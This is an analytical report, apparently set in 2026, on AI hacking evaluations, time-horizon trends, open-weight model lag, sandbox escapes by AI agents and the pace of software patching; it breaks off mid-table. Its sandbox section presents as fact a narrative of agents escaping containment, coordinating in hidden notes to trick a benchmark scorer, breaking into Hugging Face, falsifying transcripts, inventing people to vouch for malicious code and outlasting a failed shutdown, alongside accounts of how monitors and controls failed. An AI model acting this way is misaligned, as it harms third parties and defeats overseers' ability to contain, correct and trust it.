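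The best available model may have been able to solve Zero Energy from the day AISI finished it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute built its harder ranges after the April results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, five months after those results. If AISI had finished the same network in July and tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it might have correctly reported that a hardened network held against a leading model. That finding would have been out of date about two months later.

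### What each caveat does to the result

AISI switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public models, so these results, like the benchmarks in the previous section, don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on hacking help and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, but an attacker would need the model to keep complying for many hours.

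Safeguards, then, should greatly reduce the number of people who can use such a model to attack an ordinary company. They don't stop someone who has stolen the model and removed the safeguards. A developer also can't rely on them when deciding how strong its containment layers should be, because those layers exist for cases where the model doesn't behave as trained.

The result's main weakness is the lack of active defenders. Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and shut the intruder out. The models weren't told to stay hidden, and trial-and-error research may generate a lot of suspicious activity. The test doesn't show whether the models could take over a network while a competent team was watching it.

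To see how much a defending team could matter, suppose it has a 10% chance of noticing the intruder each hour. A typical GPT-6 Astra run, at 42.6 hours, would finish unnoticed about 1% of the time, a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run about 20% of the time, and the quickest run about 57% of the time. The 10% is invented, but at any constant detection rate, a faster attacker is more likely to finish unnoticed, even if it is no better at hiding, because defenders have less time to notice it.

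Some evidence suggests that evading detection is a separate skill that has improved less. In tests by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but averaged 52% on evasion challenges, almost the same as Sol's 51%. These tests predate the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and are smaller than a full network exercise, but they suggest that Zero Energy measured the abilities that had improved fastest and left out one that had hardly changed.

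The set-up error gave the models direct access to internal systems that AISI had meant to keep behind other machines. The models still had no credentials, but they effectively started where an attacker would be after getting a foothold inside the company. The result is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to break in from the internet, but better evidence of what an attacker can do once inside. Many real attackers get that far, for example by tricking an employee. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

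The foothold makes this a more realistic test of containment, because an AI agent in a sandbox also starts inside. Real networks contain mistakes like the one in this set-up too. Specialists had modelled the threats to the test network and reviewed its design, but nobody noticed the mistake until models were attacking it.

The attack was also easier because AISI turned off virtualisation-based security, a set of Windows protections that rely on the hypervisor. These protections didn't work well in a simulation that was itself running on virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps certain stored credentials away from an attacker who has taken over the rest of Windows. It is one of the harder barriers available to a Windows network, and the results can't show whether it would have stopped the models or only delayed them.

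The machines also had no patches from September 2026 or later, so they were at least ten weeks out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Many companies are further behind, but a company that patches within days would have fixed some vulnerabilities that Zero Energy may still have had.

Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems, real users or old, half-forgotten equipment. This makes it easier to attack because a model has less to search, but also harder because there are fewer weak spots to find and nobody to deceive. The goal was to gain control of one group of systems, which is only part of what a criminal or a spy would need to do. AISI didn't test whether the models could keep their access or cause damage.

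AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human expert steering the model could all improve them. AISI's description is fair for the models' ability in this kind of environment, but not for their success against real companies, where a good security team could push the success rate well below 100%. There is strong evidence that a hardened network without a response team no longer stops the best models once they are inside, but little evidence about networks that have one.

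### The cyber time horizon

A range gives only a few results, and AISI says it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. AISI's cyber time horizon allows finer comparisons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the method.

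To calculate a model's time horizon, experts first estimate how long a skilled person would need for each of a set of hacking exercises. AISI then runs the model on all of them and works out how its success rate falls as the exercises get longer. The horizon is the length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. A model with an 80% horizon of one hour completes about four in five exercises that would take an expert an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

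At 50% success, the horizon of the best models rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, meaning that the true pace might be faster. In February 2026 AISI cut its estimate to 4.7 months, measured at 80% success since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. (Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering.)

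Other researchers found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which applied METR's method with the help of ten professional security experts. In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time at tasks that would take an expert about three hours. METR's own estimate is for software engineering, not hacking.

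| Estimate | Period measured | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software tasks | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

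The starting date explains much of the variation. Lyptus Research got 9.8 months or 5.7 from the same study, depending on whether it included the years before 2024. AISI's revision from 8 months to 4.7 also dropped the earlier, slower period. Progress had probably been faster since late 2024 and the longer average hid it, so the two AISI figures should not be read as a near-doubling of speed between November and February.

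Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both AISI trends. AISI said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend. Two models are too few to settle that, and AISI's exercises were becoming too short to measure the horizons of models this capable. Both models completed nearly all of the longest exercises. A model's horizon is the exercise length at which its success rate falls to 80%, so if the rate stays above 80% throughout the set, AISI can say only that the horizon is longer than its longest exercises.

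That leaves no precise figure for the jump to the Astra models. According to Thesis9, by December 2026 AISI had repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards that year and saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing. The exercises also test real defences only indirectly. A model whose horizon doubles can do longer tasks, but a given defence won't necessarily last half as long against it.

### Larger compute budgets

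The results also depend on how many tokens AISI allows. On The Last Ones, each run had a limit of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to get further with more. The time-horizon exercises had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI kept partly because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for anyone to calculate a reliable horizon.

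The published time horizons therefore understate what a model can do for an attacker who is willing to pay for more tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit in the time-horizon exercises. That was still less than AISI had allowed on The Last Ones, a much easier network where Mythos Preview failed 7 times out of 10 in April. Bigger token budgets can't explain why Astra did better, so most of the improvement must come from better models.

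Budgets matter most for models that have narrowly failed. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but AISI notes that it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A finding that a defence held therefore applies only to the model and budget tested. Someone may later break through by spending more on the same model or less on a newer one. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell by about 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released roughly two months apart.

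### How far behind are models that anyone can run?

OpenAI can monitor its customers, refuse their requests and close their accounts. These controls don't work for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on private machines. Users can also undo much of the training that makes such a model refuse requests. The lag between the best closed and open models is therefore roughly how long defenders have before an ability becomes available without these controls.

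In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The evidence comes from two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short exercises, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, getting only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

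The same difference is larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was five months behind on short exercises, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when new. Open models may therefore lag further on long attacks than on single skills. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than exercises. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

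The open models were much cheaper to run. A 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help with attacks the model sometimes completes, but on a chain it can't finish, all 70 may stop at the same step. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this was hardly an obstacle because AISI simply asked again.

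If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026, and one as capable as GPT-6 Astra would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison can't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched only models from before Mythos Preview. The comparison also left out Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used ExploitBench and other tests to assess it separately in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

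## How have the sandboxes around AI models held so far?

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly reached the internet from test and training environments meant to keep them offline. Where operators have published a cause, the agents usually got out through a gap in the network around the sandbox. None of these escapes is known to have depended on breaking out of a hardened virtual machine, but agents seldom had a reason to try. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack such machines, the models found ways out.

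Controlled tests had already shown that models could often escape containers with known weaknesses. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes these tests, a March 2026 benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench that ran the containers inside a virtual machine with no known flaws.

### The main failures of 2026

| Date | Operator | What gave way | Time until staff noticed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
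| April to July | Anthropic, in a partner's tests | An internet connection left open by mistake | About three months for the earliest case | Break-ins at three organisations |
| 26 May | OpenAI | A flaw in an internal software service | One team noticed at about the same time | Unauthorised internet access |
| 26 June | OpenAI | A zero-day in the same service | One day, but the service stayed up for nine | Agents took over the service, which later crashed |
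| 8 July | OpenAI | Another zero-day in the same service | 11 days | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI | A container on an unpatched kernel and, separately, a leftover key | Same day | Control of a host machine and a research cluster |
| 25–28 July | AISI | Nothing; internet access was open on purpose | Up to three days | Attempted sabotage of an open-source project |
| 20 September | OpenAI | A gap in a network filter | 15 minutes | Queries to a public chatbot |

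These organisations looked for failures and published them. Others may have had similar failures without noticing or disclosing them. The table also leaves out many cases. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more in which agents took unauthorised actions online, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* added further cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

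### From a software service to Hugging Face

The most serious case happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. The agents worked in containers without internet access, but they could install software from an internal package service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the problem to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in this service and then used it to get online. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what the notes meant.

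OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes another missed chance on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its security evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July through a different zero-day, so the bypass lag for those repairs was two or three days.

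The agents may have been so quick because they had practised. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when agents had both the notes and the internet access. It later found that training had rewarded attempts to probe the surrounding systems, and that these attempts had become more common over one of the training runs behind that model.

Between 10 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They used zero-days in Hugging Face's software and credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to the break-in the next day.

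METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main goal was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

This cooperation weakened the sandbox because once the agents could share notes, hundreds could use a route that one had found. METR concluded that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Its inquiry focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, so it can't confirm OpenAI's account of either.

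Impossible tasks gave the agents a motive to attack. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages. In a later test, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. Even a hundredfold cut would still leave 12 of the 1,200 agents attacking, and a single agent can open the way for the rest if it can pass on what it finds.

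### Connections that were already open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real systems in six of them. All six took place in an environment run by the testing company Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access.

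In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran before the package registry removed it about an hour later. A third model, built for internal research, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The earliest runs dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until 24 July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

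A wider search found one more case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases came from the same partner's evaluations and had the same cause. Such searches depend on the transcripts being accurate, and they may not be. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages.

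AISI had left its connection open to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

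AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began. The alert came from general security monitoring because nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's 10 out of 122 are about one in 12. These rates aren't a fair comparison of the models' behaviour, because most of Anthropic's runs probably gave Claude little reason or opportunity to go online, while AISI gave every agent a hard task and an open connection. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules.

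The organisations also differ on how worrying the behaviour was. Anthropic concluded that in the incidents it assessed, Claude stuck to its assigned exercise and never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. In AISI's runs, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody challenged it, which makes a containment failure harder to notice. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents. Later agents found and used those messages, which makes a failure easier to repeat.

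### The September escape

The September case is the best test of whether the first round of repairs worked. On 18 August, OpenAI announced stronger sandboxes and better monitoring. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the new restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent should have been using an offline copy of the web.

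OpenAI noticed this escape much faster than the ones in July. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept going for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

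OpenAI wrote afterwards, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." The safety case, its written argument that the training run was safe, also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did catch it, but that did little good for those two and a half hours, because detection limits the damage only if something then stops the model.

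Another escape may have happened that weekend. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to that report when Kahn wrote.

### What caused the failures

Getting out of a sandbox and doing harm outside it are separate steps, and they often had different causes.

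| Cause | Getting past containment | Causing harm outside |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day | OpenAI's package service, June and July | Hugging Face |
| Known flaw | OpenAI's unpatched kernel, 19 July | – |
| Misconfiguration | Anthropic's partner; OpenAI's network filter, September | Poorly secured company systems attacked by Claude |
| Exposed credential | A key left in OpenAI's systems, 19 July | Hugging Face accounts |
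| Access left open | AISI, on purpose | – |

Some of these labels are debatable. Anthropic's cases could equally count as access left open, since the models had nothing to break through. OpenAI called the September problem a gap in its controls, which could mean a wrong setting or a flaw in the design. The table omits the 26 May escape because OpenAI hasn't made clear whether anyone already knew of the flaw involved.

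The exposed key shows how one failure can lead to another. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. From there they took control of a research cluster without needing a new flaw.

OpenAI's worst incident involved zero-days, but in the others ordinary mistakes were enough for the sandbox to fail. An operator can check for mistakes such as an open connection or an unpatched kernel before a run begins. A checklist won't find a zero-day, but an operator can reduce the number of services in which one would be useful.

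### Did agents go round the strong layer or through it?

The record seems to suggest that sandboxes are sound and that operators mainly need to secure what surrounds them. Agents got onto the internet against their operators' intentions in seven of the cases above, three at OpenAI (in May, July and September) and four at Anthropic's partner. Each time they used a network route that somebody had provided or failed to close. After OpenAI's first disclosures about the July case, the technology news site The Stack wrote that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem.

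OpenAI's later technical report complicates that conclusion because it shows that the sandbox itself did fail, although other agents had already reached the internet without breaking it. On 9 July two agents independently escaped their sandboxes and took full control of the virtual machines those sandboxes ran in. One of them then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls stopped it until it found a way round them through the package service. On 19 July agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take over the machine it ran on.

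The layers that failed on 9 and 19 July were apparently containers, which are not the strongest kind of barrier. OpenAI has not reported that agents broke through a hypervisor in July. The inference still holds, but more narrowly: agents bypassed virtual machines, while they both bypassed and broke through containers.

A weak layer can also make it hard to tell how strong the others are. An agent that finds an open connection has no reason to attack the hypervisor. AISI saw no agent try to break out of its virtual machines, and Anthropic's models had nothing to break out of, so these incidents did not test the virtual machines.

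The seven escapes all went through the network, which is only weak evidence that the virtual machine is strong. Suppose an agent would take one day on average to find a gap in the network and ten days to find a way out of the virtual machine, with a constant chance of success each day, and it uses whichever it finds first. About 91% of escapes would then go through the network, and all seven would do so about half the time. If the virtual machine would take 1,000 days instead, all seven would almost certainly go through the network. The record is therefore only about twice as likely with the 1,000-day virtual machine as with the ten-day one. The difference matters once the operator closes the network gap, because how long the sandbox holds then depends on the virtual machine.

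Better evidence comes from tests aimed at the strong layer, the virtual machine. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company's red-teaming agents, which are models assigned to attack its own defences, had found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. In August, the security firm Trail of Bits had warned in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) that nobody should assume a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent.

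Anthropic's results look more reassuring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a search of recent internal evaluations, which found no model that had broken through the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox. Models had exploited various misconfigurations, though, so this result has the same weakness as the others. OpenAI's red-team exercise is more informative about virtual machines because the agents had orders to attack them. But it used OpenAI's strongest models and a lot of computing power, so it shows what a determined attacker can do, not how often an agent working on some other task would break out.

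### What the operators changed

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the correct configuration of the test environment. By the end of August it had added a monitor that blocks escape attempts before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It also moved its high-risk security tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers must now agree to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, and to let the model try to escape under close supervision first. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, which removes one of the reasons for escape seen at OpenAI. In October Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

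AISI said it was rebuilding its cyber ranges with finer network controls and adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. Limiting access will make some tests less realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download tools.

OpenAI made the largest changes. On 20 July it began requiring a micro-VM for every workload in the affected research environment, and it later removed the package service from that environment. It also paused some training for about two weeks. In August it required monitors that read a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Such monitors already existed in July but weren't running on the ExploitGym evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would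 have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

After the September escape, OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system again. The pause ended on 1 October. Later that month, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let frontier models use the live internet during training. This removes a connection that agents could try to reach, but the September agent was already supposed to be offline, so the change will help only if the isolation works better than it did then.

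OpenAI also dealt with the failed shutdown. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In September, the model ran for about two and a half hours after the first warning.

But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system orders the halt. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If monitoring again took 15 minutes to notice an escape and the responders used their full 30 minutes, the agent would have about 45 minutes before it was stopped, almost all of it taken up by detection and review. In July the agents needed about a day to get from the exposed credentials to running code on Hugging Face's servers, so a 45-minute response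 would have stopped that attack in time.

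## Can defenders adapt as fast as attackers who use models?

Software makers are keeping up fairly well so far, but most organisations that run their software are not. In 2026 AI helped software makers fix record numbers of vulnerabilities. But organisations typically take six weeks to three months to install the fix for a vulnerability that attackers already exploit, while attackers often need only days to start exploiting a new one.

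The speed of defence matters for the forecast because past mitigations rarely had to hold alone for long. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) made up for some of the weaknesses of non-executable memory, and control-flow integrity made up for some of the weaknesses of ASLR. Meanwhile, vendors kept fixing the flaws that these mitigations made harder to exploit. If repair speeds up as much as attack does, mitigations could fail sooner without leaving systems less safe.

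### From a flaw to an installed fix

Fixing a flaw takes five steps: someone finds it, the maintainers confirm it and decide how urgent it is, they write a patch, they test the patch and ship it in an update, and everyone who runs the software installs the update.

Models speed up the first step most. Their effect on the second is more mixed, because automatic tools can confirm many memory flaws but people still have to read the reports. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) says the kernel's maintainers received five to ten reports a day in 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private mailing list for these reports "almost entirely unmanageable". The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames such backlogs for the closure of bug-reporting programmes, including the one at cURL, a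 widely used tool for transferring data.

Models can also write patches. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025. Working without human help, the finalists' systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 68%. Today's models are much stronger, but a patch is still harder to check than an exploit because it must remove the flaw without breaking anything else.

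Software updates now ship a little faster. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week cycle for its stable updates because AI was finding so many flaws, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

Speeding up only the early steps of fixing a flaw has limited value. Suppose defenders take 30 days to find a flaw, 20 to confirm and patch it, 15 to ship the patch and 43 to install it, 108 days in total. Only the 43-day figure comes from real data. If models cut the first two stages to a day each, the total is still 60 days.

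### Record numbers of fixes

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes once a month, on "Patch Tuesday".

| Month in 2026 | Flaws Microsoft fixed |
|---|---|
| June | 206 |
| July | 570 |
| August | 400 |
| September | 974 |
| October | 1,411 |
| November | 1,235 |

The June figure comes from Harper (2026), *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes*. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* that October's release contained more fixes than all of 2025, which had just over 1,100. Microsoft attributes the surge to AI, including its own system of several models that scan its code for flaws. *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) calls November's total a record too, although October's was higher.

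The rise includes serious bugs as well as trivial ones. November's fixes included 832 for flaws that let an attacker run code remotely or gain extra privileges, about twice the 414 that Weston counted for all of 2015.

Attackers were using few of these flaws when Microsoft fixed them. According to *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026), Microsoft knew of three exploited flaws among the 570 in July. It knew of one each in October and November. Most of the fixes were therefore preventive, but it is hard to say how many attacks they prevented, because attackers might never have found most of these flaws.

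Linux shows a similar rise. TechSpot reports about 500 vulnerabilities per kernel release for several years, then about 1,000 from version 7.0 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said at the launch of the agency's annual review that the project patched over a thousand in October 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

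The kernel's numbers call for more caution than Microsoft's. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that any kernel bug that could affect confidentiality, integrity or availability can count as a vulnerability. Most of the recent ones are low-priority or are in obsolete drivers and old features. The maintainers dealt with some of those by deleting the code, including an entire subsystem for ISDN, an old telephone technology. This also removed any undiscovered flaws in that code.

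Other bug-finding programmes report large numbers as well:

- GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, according to TechSpot.
- Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to New Zealand's NCSC's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*.
- Project DROMOS, a British government pilot, found "hundreds of potential security issues" in live government systems.

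These totals can't be added up or ranked, because some count potential problems and others count confirmed flaws. None measures how many fixes reached users.

### Installing the fixes

Organisations were getting slower at installing important fixes even before the surge. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the 13,000 organisations in the telecoms company Verizon's annual breach report had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that the credit-rating firm Moody's found a median of 87 days.

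A growing workload explains the slowdown in Verizon's figures better than AI, which can't be the cause because the data predate the rise of AI bug-finding. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the organisations proactively fixed 63.7 million instances of vulnerabilities in 2025, about 30% more than the year before. But the total rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million, so the share they fixed fell from about 17% to about 12%.

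Large organisations have reasons to patch slowly. They test updates before installing them, and contracts may limit when they can take a system down. The work is also unpopular. In a survey that Muncaster cites, 22% of British security chiefs said they had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Patch Tuesday.

Attackers can move much faster. The security firm Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) also covers Rapid7's findings.

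Exploitation looks much slower in a longer record. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) measured the time from publication to confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws on the US government's list. The median was 272 days, and only 23% of the flaws were on the list within a week of publication. Part of the difference arises because the list began in November 2021 and took in many older flaws, so its dates can be years later than the first attack. But the two findings can both be true, because attackers start using some new flaws within days, and old ones stay useful for years on the many machines that never get the fix.

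More patches can help attackers for a while, because a patch shows where the flaw was. Microsoft fixed about three flaws a day on average before the surge, and about 30 a day from July to November. If a customer takes 43 days to install each fix, the number of publicly known flaws open on that customer's systems rises from about 130 to about 1,290. To keep it at 130, the customer would have to install updates within about four days. This is a rough illustration, since no customer runs every Microsoft product, and one Windows update installs many fixes at once.

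Most of those open flaws would never have mattered in the past. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of vulnerabilities, so an organisation can get much of the benefit of patching by fixing those first. But attackers may have ignored the rest partly because writing an exploit took skilled labour. If models make exploits easier to write, the subset could grow, and data on past attacks would be a poor guide to which flaws can wait.

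Operators of AI agents are better placed than most companies to adapt quickly, because they control their own machines and can rebuild a container in minutes. Even so, one of the containers that OpenAI's agents escaped on 19 July ran on a kernel with a publicly known flaw.

### Do flaws run out?

Defenders who find and fix flaws faster should eventually leave attackers with little to find, provided the program contains a limited number of flaws. If the number is practically endless, defenders could fix a thousand a month without making an attacker's next search much harder.

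In their classic study *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter asked whether software gets safer with age. They traced vulnerabilities reported in the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years and 15 versions. They found that 62% were already in the code when the study period began. People reported fewer of these old flaws over time, which suggests that the supply was shrinking. But it shrank slowly. The old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, even though OpenBSD was known for its careful code reviews.

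Google later found a similar pattern in Android. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

Those studies could count only reported flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits and the vulnerabilities behind them, most of which had once been secret. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after someone first discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. Defenders and attackers were therefore mostly finding different flaws, and fixing the ones defenders found did little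 to stop attackers' exploits from working.

If AI bug-finding made outsiders ten times as likely to find any given flaw, the average life of a zero-day would fall from 6.9 years to about eight months. Attackers with a stockpile would lose most of it, but they could also replace it faster. In RAND's data, the median time to develop an exploit was 22 days, and models now write some exploits in hours.

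The flaws that models have found suggest a larger supply of undiscovered flaws than the older studies did. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found would date from about 1999, so it was probably in the code, unreported, for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. The rising count in Linux also gives no sign that the supply is running out. But one old flaw isn't enough to estimate how many others remain, and counts rise when people search harder even if the supply is shrinking.

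A better test is how often separate searches find the same flaws. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200 flaws that such searches can find. If only two are the same, the estimate would be about 5,000. The monthly patch totals don't include this information. Even if they did, searches by similar models would overlap too much, because the models miss the same kinds of flaws, and the estimate would be too low.

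The evidence best fits the view that the supply of flaws depends on who is searching. A given method gradually uses up the flaws it can find, and then a better model finds deeper ones. If so, defenders who fix the flaws today's models can find gain lasting safety only against attackers whose models are no better than those. Meanwhile, new code adds more flaws.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

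Some defences avoid this race by making a whole class of flaw impossible or much harder to exploit, so they are closer to hard barriers than to measures that only slow attackers down.

| Defence | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
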